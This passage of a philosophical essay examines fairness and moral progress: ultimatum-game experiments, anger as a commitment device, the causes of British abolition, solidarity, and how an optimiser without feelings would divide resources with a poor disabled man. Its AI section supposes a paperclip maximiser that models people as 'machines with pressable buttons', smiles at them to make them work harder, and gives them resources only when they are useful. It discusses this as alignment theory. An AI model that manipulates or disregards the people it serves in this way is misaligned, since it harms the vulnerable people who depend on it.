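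The formula also leaves out part of what people object to. In some rounds of Knoch and colleagues' experiment, a computer chose the offer at random, but a human partner still got the rest of the money. The formula predicts as many refusals in these rounds as when the partner chose the offer, because the outcomes were the same. But people accepted 67% of the computer's lowest offers and only 24% of a human partner's. Most of them seem to have objected more to the partner's greed than to the unequal result.

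In a variant called the impunity game, Ana keeps her share whatever Ben does. If he accepts 2 euros, the outcome is worth −1 to him, as before. If he refuses, he gets nothing while she keeps 8, which is worth 0 − 0.5 × 8 = −4 to him. By the formula, he should always accept. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes of Fairness-Related Decision Making* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2015) found that people refuse less often in this game than in the ultimatum game. But in experiments by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, about 40% of participants still refused unfair offers, even though refusing cost the proposer nothing.

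A programmer could add one term to the formula for bad intentions and another for the indignity of accepting a very small share. An optimiser can apply the finished formula without emotion, but the programmer would have added those terms because people care about such things and get angry about them. This lends some support to the collective claim, that the norms a society passes on depend on its members' feelings.

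### Anger as a commitment

Refusing 2 euros leaves Ben with nothing, so it is not obvious why anyone would be disposed to refuse. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that anger can benefit the person who feels it, because other people behave differently when they expect it.

In one of his examples, a man owns a 200-dollar briefcase that an acquaintance would like to steal. To get it back, the man would have to spend a day in court and lose 300 dollars in earnings. If the acquaintance knows that the man would go to court only if it paid, he can steal the briefcase safely. If he knows that the man would be furious enough to go to court whatever it cost him, he leaves it alone, and the man keeps his briefcase without having to get angry.

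The same logic applies to Ben. A calm, selfish Ben could threaten to refuse a low offer, but Ana would know that he'd take the money anyway. Anger makes the threat credible because it commits him to refusing even though he'd lose money. This works only if other people can tell who has a temper. Frank thought that they often can, because facial expressions and other signs of emotion are hard to fake.

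This explains why anger might have evolved, and why people still refuse low offers from strangers they will never meet again. If anger is useful because it commits people in advance, anything else that commits them could replace it, such as a contract or, for a program, code that others can inspect.

### Refusing some of the time

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described such a policy in a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Suppose Ben thinks that 5 of the 10 euros is Ana's fair share. If she tries to keep more, he accepts with a probability just low enough that she averages slightly less than 5. If she tries to keep 8, for example, he accepts with a probability just under 5/8. At exactly 5/8 she would average 8 × 5/8 = 5 euros, the same as from an even split, so at any lower probability she would do better to split evenly.

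| Ana keeps | Ben accepts | Ana's average | Ben's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Always | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 83% of the time | 4.98 | 3.32 |
| 7 | 71% of the time | 4.97 | 2.13 |
| 8 | 62% of the time | 4.96 | 1.24 |
| 9 | 55% of the time | 4.95 | 0.55 |

If Ben followed the Fehr–Schmidt formula instead, with an envy weight of 0.5, Ana could offer him 2.5 and keep 7.5. Under the probabilistic policy, her best offer is half.

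He could also deter her by refusing every offer below 5. But Ana may honestly believe that she deserves 6 because she did more of the work, and if both insist on their own idea of fairness, they will never reach a deal. With the probabilistic policy, they reach one about five times out of six, and Ana still gains nothing by exaggerating her claim.

Human anger can have much the same effect. In the experiment by Gospic and colleagues, the placebo group accepted 62.4% of the offers in which the stranger kept 80%. With a stake of 100 Swedish crowns, a proposer would average 49.9 crowns from that group by trying to keep 80, and 50 by splitting the money evenly. The sedated group accepted 81% of the unfair offers, which would raise the greedy proposer's average to about 65. The match between 62.4% and 5/8 is a coincidence, and other groups refuse far more. But these results show how a moderate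 tendency to refuse can make greed unprofitable, and how much a proposer could gain if responders lost some of it.

The policy works only under demanding conditions. Ben has to stick to it even when refusing costs him money. An optimiser that considers only the current offer would fail to do this, because 2 euros is always better than nothing. It would have to choose a policy in advance, taking into account how other people will respond. Ana has to know the policy and believe that Ben will follow it. She can learn little about how likely he is to refuse from one acceptance, so she would need to see many of his past decisions or inspect his code. If she knows nothing about the policy, it only costs him money. Ben also has to be able to withhold something the proposer needs, and people with little bargaining power may have nothing to withhold.

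Above all, the policy requires someone to have already decided what is fair, so it works equally well for a bully. If Ben thinks he deserves 9 euros and Ana deserves 1, he will accept her offer of an even split with a probability just under 1/5, and she will average slightly less than 1 euro. She would do better to give him the 9 he demands. Anger has the same weakness, since people can be furious at losing a privilege they should never have had.

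## Have sympathy and solidarity driven moral progress?

Neither anger nor a bargaining policy settles what Ben's fair share is. People mostly learn what is fair from their society, and societies change their views. In 1780 British law allowed merchants to buy Africans and sell them in the Caribbean. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807, and by 1838 the enslaved people of the British Caribbean were free. Philosophers treat the abolition of slavery as the standard example of moral progress, meaning a lasting moral improvement in beliefs, conduct or institutions. If feelings brought about abolition, that would support the collective claim that a society's norms depend on its members' feelings. Those feelings could be the sympathy of onlookers or the anger of the people who were wronged.

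### Rorty's case for sad stories

The American philosopher Richard Rorty made the best-known case for sympathy. His *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality* (1998) starts from the war in Bosnia. Serb guards who tortured Muslim prisoners did not think they were violating human rights, because they did not see Muslims as fully human. Thomas Jefferson could own slaves and still think it self-evident that all men had inalienable rights, because he had convinced himself that black people lived more by sensation than by reflection. A better principle would not have helped the guards or Jefferson, because people can accept that all human beings have rights and still be cruel to those they don't count as human.

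Rorty therefore thought of moral progress as a widening of the group that people call "us". Eurozine's *Rorty and the democratic power of the novel* explains that he expected people to come to see strangers as "one of us" through detailed descriptions of their lives in journalism, docudramas and above all novels. In Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852), an enslaved mother learns that her owner has sold her small son, and she runs away with him that night. A white reader who imagines losing her own child may stop thinking that the mother's race matters. Rorty called this "sentimental education" and cheerfully admitted that it manipulates people's feelings.

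In *Liberalism, Sympathy and Security*, Rorty writes, "It was wrong, but not irrational, for the Greeks to hold slaves." He thinks modern Europeans and Americans are morally better than Pericles or Jefferson only because they are better at imagining themselves in a slave's position. For Rorty, reasoning means making one's beliefs fit with what one's community already accepts. If the community doesn't take certain people seriously, its members can reason perfectly well without ever considering those people's complaints. He points out that people form societies to protect koalas but slaughter pigs, which are more intelligent, because a pig's face is the wrong shape for the expressions we see in conversation.

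Sentimental education works only on people who can "relax long enough to listen", a phrase that *The Role of Sentiment in Grounding Human Rights* quotes. Almost everyone sympathises with family and friends, but Rorty thought that for most of history life had been too hard and uncertain for people to sympathise with anyone very different from themselves. He believed that prosperity made well-off white Americans more generous between 1945 and 1980, and that they became more selfish afterwards because they feared, with good reason, that their children would be worse off than they were.

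Security can't be enough to produce sympathy, since the planters of Jamaica and Virginia were rich and had plenty of time to read novels. Rorty could answer that security only makes sympathy possible, and that someone still has to tell the stories that arouse it. But the planters also had a strong interest in ignoring those stories, and defenders of slavery could tell their own. Within a few years of Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Southern writers had published more than a dozen novels about kind masters and contented slaves.

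### Where sympathy runs out

Rorty's own example from Bosnia raises a further difficulty. The prisoners could not wait for their guards to learn sympathy from novels. They needed someone to stop the guards, and later a court to try the guards. In 1993 the United Nations set up a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose judges had to apply the same law to all victims, whether or not they found them sympathetic. Horror at the news may well have moved governments to create the tribunal. But principles and institutions matter most where sympathy fails. For example, a prisoner who has done something revolting most needs a rule against beating prisoners, because he gets little sympathy from anyone.

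Sympathy also doesn't determine who should do what. Someone who reads a moving report about a famine may want to help but not know whether the duty to pay falls on her, her government or the companies that exported the grain.

Rorty's reasonable reply was that people will not maintain institutions for the benefit of those they don't care about. He thought the future of European welfare states depended on whether the Dutch, the Danes and the Germans came to see the children of immigrants as fellow citizens. But his claim is about what sustains institutions, and they can still do things that sympathy cannot.

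The philosopher Martha Nussbaum shares Rorty's enthusiasm for novels but not his low opinion of moral theory. In *Poetic Justice* (1995), she treats imagining other people's lives as essential to rational argument, but doesn't think it can replace reasoning from rules. According to Eurozine, she thinks an ethics that uses emotions in this way is more rational than one that excludes them. On her view, a novel such as Dickens's *Hard Times* can show a reader what factory work does to people, but the reader needs some account of justice to decide what those people are owed, and may conclude from it that some of her pity is misplaced.

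Rorty thought such theories were limited to the moral vocabulary people already had, so anyone relying on them would miss "a voice saying something never heard before". He may be right about how people first notice a new complaint. But they still have to decide whether the complaint is justified, and imagination is a poor guide because a reader can imagine being a ruined planter as vividly as being a slave.

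### Did better reasoning widen the circle?

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks reason is what widens moral concern. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981) he argues that humans evolved to care about their relatives and about people who return favours. But people who live together also have to justify their conduct to one another. Saying "it benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they look for reasons that others could accept. Once someone admits that her own interests count no more than her neighbour's, she needs a reason why her neighbour's should count more than a foreigner's. Singer compares reasoning to stepping onto an escalator, which may carry people further than they meant to go.

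In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker attributes past moral improvements partly to "a rise in the quality of everyone's thinking". As evidence he cites the Flynn effect, the steady increase in intelligence test scores during the twentieth century.

In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) conclude that nobody knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They focus on the most detailed theory of how it might, which comes from the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell. On this theory, people who learn new facts notice that they have been treating similar cases differently, and they change their minds to be consistent. For example, a man who learns that women do well in high-status jobs may see that he has no reason to keep them out.

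Kumar and Campbell's experimental evidence comes from trolley dilemmas. People judge diverting a trolley differently if they have just considered pushing a man in front of it, perhaps because they want to be consistent. But in one of the main experiments, their answers shifted by an average of only half a point on a seven-point scale. Changing one's mind about whether slavery is just would take a far bigger shift, and the dilemmas have nothing to do with equality. Pinker's evidence has a similar weakness, since it isn't clear that people with higher test scores reason about morality more often or more effectively.

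The historical evidence has other gaps. Suppose knowledge about slavery and opposition to it spread in the same decades. To credit reasoning for the opposition, we would need to know that the same people learned the facts and then changed their minds, and that nothing else, such as prosperity or social pressure, caused both. Nobody has such data for any of the usual historical examples.

Even if new facts did change people's minds, they may have done so by arousing sympathy, guilt or outrage. Rehren and Blunden cite research on contact between social groups, which seems to reduce prejudice mainly by making people less anxious about the other group and better at empathy and perspective-taking, and less by teaching them about the group. This research is some of the best evidence for Rorty's view, and the finding about anxiety fits his claim about security. But the research concerns meeting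 people, not reading about them, and the correlation may partly reflect tolerant people seeking out such meetings.

Rehren and Blunden's doubts about reasoning concern only whether large numbers of people reasoned their way to better beliefs. A few people might have done so and then spread their conclusions through laws, prestige or the pressure to conform. Rorty's theory would do no better by the same standards, because nobody measured how many readers of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* changed their minds about slavery or how many already opposed it. Historians can't fill these gaps, but they can say in some detail who started a particular movement and what its campaigners wanted.

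### Why the British movement began in the late 1780s

According to Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023), most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all considered it unalterable. That began to change in 1787, when a small group in London founded a society to abolish the trade. Within five years the country was full of antislavery pamphlets, and hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions.

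Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University, finds in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that people already had these feelings earlier. He describes many who learned about the slave trade, were horrified, and did nothing. He compares them to people today who know that farms treat animals cruelly but eat meat anyway, because "it's just what we do". The people Brown describes had judged the trade to be wrong, and many of them seem to have felt sympathy, but neither moved them to act. This is awkward for Rorty's theory, since sympathy for the enslaved was common well before it had much effect.

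Brown's explanation is that the American Revolution turned slavery into a political issue. Until then, silence about it had suited everyone in the British Empire except the enslaved. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Both sides had thereby admitted that slavery deserved blame, though very little changed at first.

After the war, opposing the slave trade became useful to several groups at once. The Quakers, a Christian sect long opposed to violence, had first given up slaveholding to keep their community pure, and then took the cause to the public. Others wanted to defend the empire's reputation, or to attack it. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important campaigner in England, was a young man who hoped to make his name. Brown can think of only one opponent of slavery, the Quaker Anthony Benezet, who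 had no other purpose that mattered to him as much. Brown concludes that people bring all their concerns to whatever they do, not that the rest were insincere. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that ideals were not enough, and that the change also had to seem useful to important people.

Feeling still mattered. Brown now gives more weight than he once did to the new respect that people in this period had for strong emotion, which earlier generations had tried to control. The campaigners deliberately appealed to it. They distributed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, with 454 people packed into the hold, and Clarkson wrote that it made "an instantaneous impression of horror upon all who saw it". This is a strong example of what Rorty describes. But people had been horrified before and had lacked an organisation that gave them something to do about it, such as signing a petition or giving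 up sugar from slave plantations.

Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, thinks that the decisive motive for British abolition was national honour. She argues that the British public already knew slavery was wrong, and that even the trade's defenders in Parliament avoided questions of justice and talked about commerce. People kept quiet because they shared an idea of the honourable Briton as someone who stood up for property, free trade and the glory of the empire. The campaigners addressed their readers as Britons and offered them another idea of honour. They said that British freedom meant freedom from arbitrary power, and that a master had arbitrary power over a slave.

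A court ruling had already helped them in 1772, when Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, decided that James Somerset's master could not force him to leave England after he had escaped. The ruling was narrow, but much of the public took it to mean that English law did not recognise slavery.

Tam's claim about what the public knew is doubtful. She herself quotes Robert Bisset, who wrote in 1805 that "the whole nation" had once agreed that Africans could be property. But her explanation doesn't depend on everyone having known. Whatever people believed about slavery before, a threat to their honour could have given them a new reason to act. Tam treats honour as a source of reasons, but she describes the public as moving from apathy to shame, so an emotion other than sympathy may have moved them. A Briton could be ashamed of his country's slave trade without imagining conditions in the hold of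 the *Brookes*.

### Did social and economic conditions do most of the work?

The philosopher Julia Hermann doubts that any single motive, or any moral insight, comes first in moral progress. In Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, she argues against the view that thinkers discover what is right and reformers then put it into practice. She says legislators learn what justice requires as they draft laws and try out new policies. People's experiences of oppression and discrimination are also crucial, and some of the changes that help come from self-interest. Hermann thinks the main driving force is change in social and economic conditions and in what people can know.

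Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell suggest in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that evolution gave human beings a moral psychology that adapts to conditions. They think people become suspicious of outsiders when threatened by disease, hunger or attack, and can include outsiders at less risk when life is safe. This resembles Rorty's claim about security, with an evolutionary explanation added.

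The history of abolition fits these theories only partly. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but the Lords delayed. Then revolution in France, a slave revolt in the French colony of Saint-Domingue and war with France frightened the British ruling class, and the campaign faded for about a decade. Rorty, Buchanan and Powell would expect this. Yet Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, when the war was far from over.

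Economic decline does not explain the British abolition movement either, because the movement arose when the slave trade was at its height. Brown knows of no slaveholding society that gave up slavery because it had had enough. He thinks that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century and that no country abolished it without British pressure or example. Prosperity may have helped a campaign succeed in Britain, but it doesn't explain why anyone started one.

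### Pressure from the enslaved

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that appeals to the conscience of the powerful largely failed until enslaved people and their allies contested that power. In Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she says that powerful people tend to make rules that suit themselves and then assume the rules suit everyone. Many slaveholders sincerely thought they were doing right, and they wrote many volumes claiming that slaves were happier than factory workers in the North, whose employers dismissed them when trade was bad.

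Arguments did not get far against slavery. Abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us. Defenders of slavery replied that the rule told a master to treat his slaves as he would want a master to treat him if he were a slave. They said this required him to be kind to them but not to free them, just as a judge doesn't have to release a burglar because he would want to be released if he were the burglar. The reply works equally well against sentimental education, because a master who imagined himself in his slave's place could conclude that the slave needed a better master rather than freedom.

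The sympathy of slavery's opponents was flawed too. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment philosopher, wanted women to have equal rights at once but thought most slaves should wait decades for their freedom. As Tam explains, he imagined that freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could meanwhile teach them to use freedom responsibly. Many white abolitionists objected mainly to the cruelty of slavery and thought white people owed slaves pity and protection. Black abolitionists told them the goal was full legal and political rights.

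One emblem of the British abolitionist campaign, made by Josiah Wedgwood's pottery, showed a kneeling man in chains asking "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" He is pleading to be counted as "one of us". According to Brown, none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves, though Benezet may have come closest.

Anderson's remedy is what she calls contention, which includes protests, boycotts, escapes and rebellions. Contention makes it harder for powerful people to ignore a complaint, and it also gives them evidence. For example, a steady stream of people escaped from slavery to the North, while no free workers went south to become slaves. Even an observer with no sympathy for anyone could see that this is a very good reason to reject the claim that slaves were better off than free workers. Likewise, black soldiers refuted the claim that black people were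 unfit for freedom.

The argument continued after emancipation. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines how freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States shaped the meaning of free labour by disputing its terms. When freed people refused to work long hours on plantations, they were growing their own food and working for themselves. Many white observers called them lazy, even though the same observers meant this kind of independence when they talked about freedom for white people.

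Anderson's favourite example of a changed conscience is John Newton, a deeply religious man who captained slave ships and later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". In her account, as summarised in the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton had no scruples about the trade until the abolitionist movement began to challenge it seriously. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind before the movement began, and that only his willingness to say so in public changed in 1788.

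Tam also thinks the British campaign doesn't fit Anderson's theory. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, who had both been slaves, wrote influential books and campaigned in Britain, but most campaigners were white Britons talking to other white Britons. Enslaved people had also rebelled for centuries, so rebellion alone can't explain why the breakthrough came between 1787 and 1807.

This objection is strong for the slave trade but weaker for slavery itself. The rebels of Saint-Domingue defeated the French and founded Haiti in 1804. In the last days of 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work and then rose in revolt, and Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833. The revolt probably helped, because it showed how hard it would be to maintain slavery. It was not the only cause, since the campaign in Britain was very large by then and an electoral reform in 1832 had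 removed many of the planters' allies from Parliament.

Anderson draws a general lesson from a few cases, mostly slavery and the American civil rights movement, in which the oppressed were able to resist. But laws have also protected those who can't resist. Parliament banned cruelty to cattle in 1822, and some laws protect infants and future generations. If moral progress always required its beneficiaries to fight for it, these groups would have no hope of it. The evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that contention corrects the self-serving mistakes of people who profit from a wrong. Victims who can't resist depend on other people's sympathy or principles, and they can't tell those people what they have got wrong.

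### The anger of the oppressed

Anger is an obvious candidate for what moved the rebels in Jamaica, since it was not the sympathy of onlookers. People feel sympathy when someone is badly off, and making that person more comfortable can satisfy it, whereas anger is a response to a wrong, and an angry person wants the wrongdoer to stop and to answer for it. Sympathy alone could therefore support the campaign to make slavery kinder, which followed the abolition of the slave trade and came before the demand for emancipation.

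In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, refused to argue that slavery was wrong. He said that everyone on earth knew it was wrong *for themselves*, and that "it is not light that is needed, but fire."

Anger would also help to explain why people took such risks. Brown told 80,000 Hours that an enslaved person who crossed a line could lose an ear or an arm, so anyone who weighed only the likely harms and benefits would often have submitted. Robert Frank's argument about the stolen briefcase applies here, since masters have more reason to be careful with people who may fight back however much they suffer for it. But we know little about what most rebels and runaways felt, because few left any record. A woman might run away out of fear, or because her owner was about to sell her child, so her escape is poor evidence that she was angry, though it is good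 evidence that she rejected slavery.

Philosophers disagree about whether anger is good in politics. Although Nussbaum trusts sympathy, she argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) that anger normally includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, and that this suffering does nothing to repair the wrong. She makes an exception for what she calls transition-anger, the thought that something is outrageous and must not happen again. Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it makes matters worse. Victims then have to choose between responding fittingly and protecting their own interests, and she considers this choice a further injustice.

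Transition-anger is close to a moral judgment plus a determination to act on it. If that is the useful part of anger, a functional emotion might replace it. Srinivasan's defence of anger is harder to apply to an agent that feels nothing, because she values anger partly as a way of appreciating an injustice, not only for what it gets people to do.

### Does solidarity need fellow feeling?

People who gave up sugar showed solidarity in the wide sense, because they took sides with the enslaved and accepted a small burden themselves. Rorty thought that people act this way mainly for those they see as their own kind. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), he supposed that the Danes and Italians who hid Jews from the Nazis, if asked why, would have said that they were helping a fellow Jutlander, a fellow Milanese or another parent of small children. He thought that "a fellow human being"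 was too weak a reason to risk one's life.

The political theorist Norman Geras compared Rorty's claim with what rescuers had said about their motives. In *Solidarity in the Conversation of Humankind* (1995), he reports that many said they helped because the people in danger were human beings, the reason Rorty thought too weak. Most of this testimony dates from long after the war, and people may remember their motives as better than they were. Rescuers who gave this reason may also have felt a great deal of pity. But the testimony suggests that people can take enormous risks for others without first thinking of them as members of their own group.

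Avery Kolers leaves fellow feeling out of solidarity. In *A Moral Theory of Solidarity* (2016), he describes solidarity as political action on other people's terms, which people owe to those whom society treats inequitably. Suppose the cleaners at a university vote to strike, and a lecturer supports their cause but thinks a petition would work better. On Kolers's account, solidarity requires her to respect the picket line. If she helped only when she agreed with the cleaners' plan, she would be acting on her own judgment and overruling them, as other people often do.

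The abolitionists would have done better to defer to the slaves. Condorcet's sympathy left him free to decide for them how long they should wait for freedom, whereas a duty to defer would have required him to find out what they wanted. Rorty thinks people must come to feel that the enslaved are "one of us" before they will take their side. Kolers thinks people have a duty to take their side whether or not anyone feels anything for them, so the duty also covers people whom nobody finds appealing.

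Such a duty may not move anyone. The lecturer would have to lose a day's pay for people she feels nothing for, in support of a plan she thinks is mistaken. She might do it simply because she wants to do her duty, like Kant's grieving philanthropist. Tam's account of social norms suggests another motive. Tam thinks that few people are moved by morality alone and that most are moved by what their own group expects of them. Someone who grew up in a union town may refuse to cross any picket line, including that of strangers whose demands she has never read. Her motive still depends on a "we", but that group consists of the people who keep the rule with her and need not include the cleaners.

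Kolers's account has more trouble with whom to defer to. In 1843 a national convention of black Americans met in Buffalo. Henry Highland Garnet, who had escaped from slavery as a child, proposed an address that urged the enslaved to refuse to work and to resist their masters, even at the risk of death. Douglass opposed it, and the convention voted not to endorse it, by a margin of one. A white abolitionist who wanted to defer to those who had been slaves could not have followed both men. She could have followed the majority, but the people whose lives were at stake were on plantations in the South and had no vote.

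Someone with a duty to defer to whoever is treated inequitably would also have had to decide which group that was. The planters of the British Caribbean complained that emancipation would treat them unjustly by taking their property. Parliament agreed enough to pay slaveholders £20 million in compensation, while the people they had enslaved got nothing. Before deferring to the enslaved people, she would have had to work out that they had the better claim, and she couldn't have settled that by deferring to either side.

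## How would an optimiser without feelings answer the claims of the disadvantaged?

The planters and the people they had enslaved both complained of injustice. An optimiser without feelings would have no sympathy for either side, so its answer would depend on its objective.

Suppose an optimiser has 100 units of food, fuel and medicine to divide between Ana and Ben. Ben was born with a disability, is much poorer than Ana and has little power over anyone. He says his share is too small. He might get anything from nothing to 80 units, depending on the optimiser's objective.

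### An objective that leaves people out

An optimiser whose objective is to make as many paperclips as possible would give Ben a unit only if no other use of it would lead to more paperclips. If he can repair its machines and needs 5 units to stay fit for work, he would get 5, but he would get nothing if a robot could do the repairs for 4. The same rule applies to Ana, though she can probably contribute more.

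Such an agent could still understand Ben very well. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Sympathetic Minds* that a human brain is too complicated for anyone to work out from scratch, so people predict one another by making their own brains behave like the other person's. He calls this empathy, though he means something closer to perspective-taking. In his account, sympathy evolved as a further step because people who are hurt by their friends' pain will help them in all sorts of situations. An AI could skip both steps by running a separate model of Ben, which need not affect the AI's goals. To a paperclip maximiser, people are "just machines with pressable buttons", and it might smile at Ben if that made him work harder.

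Yudkowsky's story about evolution relies on mirror neurons, whose role in human empathy is still disputed. But the point about machines doesn't depend on that story, because predicting what someone will do doesn't require caring what happens to him.

An indifferent agent might also keep its promises. Yudkowsky thinks that aliens without sympathy could honour a treaty from "calculated fear of reprisal". Bostrom (2012) says in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent might make keeping its commitments a final goal, and let others verify this, because they would otherwise refuse to deal with it. Neither reason helps Ben if he can't retaliate and has nothing to trade.

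According to what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals, so a more intelligent optimiser need not realise that Ben matters. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning the rest of his week.

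The thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act, but it doesn't depend on that view. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate action, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs.

Internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate, seems to offer more hope. If there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence would presumably discover them and, if internalism is correct, be moved to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of those who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that such truths exist, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

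In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung reports these figures but thinks the argument misunderstands internalism. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalists will say that, like any amoralist, it isn't really making a moral judgment, so internalism gives no reason to expect the machine to stop.

Dung gives a similar answer to people who think that moral insight is part of general intelligence. They may be right, in which case the optimiser could write excellent papers on what society owes to Ben. It would still have no reason to change its objective, because it would make fewer paperclips if it wanted something else. This reasoning works best for an agent with a single fixed goal. Dung leaves open whether training a system to handle a wide range of complex tasks limits which goals it can end up with.

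### What Ben can get by bargaining

Now suppose the optimiser acts for Ana and tries to get her as many units as possible, but it needs Ben's cooperation to get all 100. Without a deal, Ana can get 40 units and Ben gets nothing.

The classic solution comes from the mathematician John Nash. In 1950 Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, listed some conditions that a reasonable deal should meet. For example, no other deal should be better for both sides, and people in identical positions should get the same. He proved that only one rule meets all his conditions, which is to maximise the product of what the two sides gain compared with having no deal. If Ana gets *x* units, the rule maximises

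(*x* − 40) × (100 − *x*)

The product is largest when *x* is 70. Ana and Ben then gain 30 each, and 30 × 30 = 900. An even split would give only 10 × 50 = 500. In effect, Ana keeps the 40 units she could have had anyway and they share the other 60 equally, so Ben ends up with 30. (This assumes that every unit is worth as much to its owner as the last.)

Ben's poverty affects the result only by weakening his bargaining position. If Ana could secure 80 units without him, he would get 10, and if she could secure all 100, he would get nothing. Suppose instead that she could secure 40, but Ben can threaten to burn down a barn that holds 20 of them. She would then have only 20 without a deal, so the solution becomes 60 for her and 40 for him. Ben gains 10 units from the threat even if he never carries it out.

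In *Of Justice*, Hume imagines creatures that live among humans and can reason, but are so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice, and that they could own nothing we wanted to take. Their only protection would be our "compassion and kindness", which an optimiser without feelings would not offer.

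Hume thought that animals were plainly in this position. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see American Indians in the same way, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. Men in many nations, he said, had reduced women to "like slavery". The philosopher Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, thinks he had the relations between men and women in mind throughout. On her charitable reading, he means only that the weak can't depend on rules that stronger people have made to suit themselves. Such rules may still protect them, as the law protects children, who have no part in making it. On this reading, the passage is a fair description of how the bargaining optimiser would treat Ben, but it doesn't defend that treatment.

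In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that moral rules are those self-interested people would accept in a bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry, he excluded from the bargain anything a person had gained by making someone else worse off. If Ana took her 40 units from Ben, they don't count, so both start from zero. Because the units are worth the same to each, they get 50 each.

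If Ana came by her 40 units honestly, Gauthier's theory gives the same answer as Nash's. Gauthier measures what each side gives up as a share of the most it could have gained, and makes the larger share as small as possible. Ana could gain at most 60, and so could Ben, since she won't accept less than 40. If Ana gets 70 and Ben gets 30, each gives up half of the possible gain, and any other split would make one of them give up more. In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating the problem as a bargain and proposed to make the smallest proportional gain as large as possible, which again gives 70 and 30.

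The rule about past robbery helps Ben, but an optimiser acting for Ana may have no reason to accept it. Gauthier defends the rule by arguing that people won't keep an agreement that rests on coercion. That matters to Ana only if Ben could hurt her by breaking the agreement.

People who can offer nothing are an even harder case for a theory of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to include them. Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people can contribute with the right support, so paying for that support benefits everyone. He also argues that people would agree to insure one another against needs too great to be repaid. But people who know they are healthy have little reason to pay as much for this insurance as Ben does. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers suggest that people who depend on others contribute by trusting them, since trust makes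 cooperation easier for everyone. An optimiser might value Ben's trust for that reason, but no more than it would value a lock that saved it as much effort.

In another proposal, Bob refuses to make a deal with Jane unless she also accepts a duty not to harm his dog. Ben could get similar protection if Ana needed something from someone who cared about him. The optimiser would need no feelings, but Ben's share would depend on that person's feelings and on how well they lasted when protecting him required greater sacrifices.

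### Counting Ben's welfare

Designers could avoid all this by making welfare the objective. They would then have to decide how to measure it and how to combine Ana's with Ben's. Suppose that *x* units give Ana a welfare of 2√*x*, and *y* units give Ben a welfare of √*y*. Each extra unit then does less good than the one before, and Ben, because of his disability, gets half as much welfare as Ana from the same number of units.

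| Objective | Ana's units | Ben's units | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest sum of welfare | 80 | 20 | 17.9 | 4.5 |
| Largest sum of logarithms | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| Best result for whoever is worse off | 20 | 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

The sum is largest when one more unit would do Ana as much good as it would do Ben. With these formulas, that happens only when she has four times as many units as he does.

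The economist Amartya Sen made this kind of case famous as an objection to utilitarianism. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) compares a disabled person with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much good from any income. The utilitarian gives the wizard more income, so the disabled person loses twice, because he gets less good from each unit of income and receives fewer units.

Sen doesn't claim that every disadvantaged person would lose out. Suppose that Ben is in constant pain, which medicine relieves, so that his welfare is 2√*y* − 15 while Ana's is √*x*. Maximising the sum now gives him 80 units, and he is still worse off than she is. But he gets them because a given amount raises his welfare twice as much as it would raise hers. The optimiser would give him the same 80 units if the 15 points of pain were left out of the calculation.

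Hume noticed that units usually do more good for people who have few of them. When we depart from equality, he wrote, "we rob the poor of more satisfaction than we add to the rich." If Ana and Ben got equal benefit from equal shares, an even split would produce the largest total benefit. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because the equality is an accidental result of people being alike.

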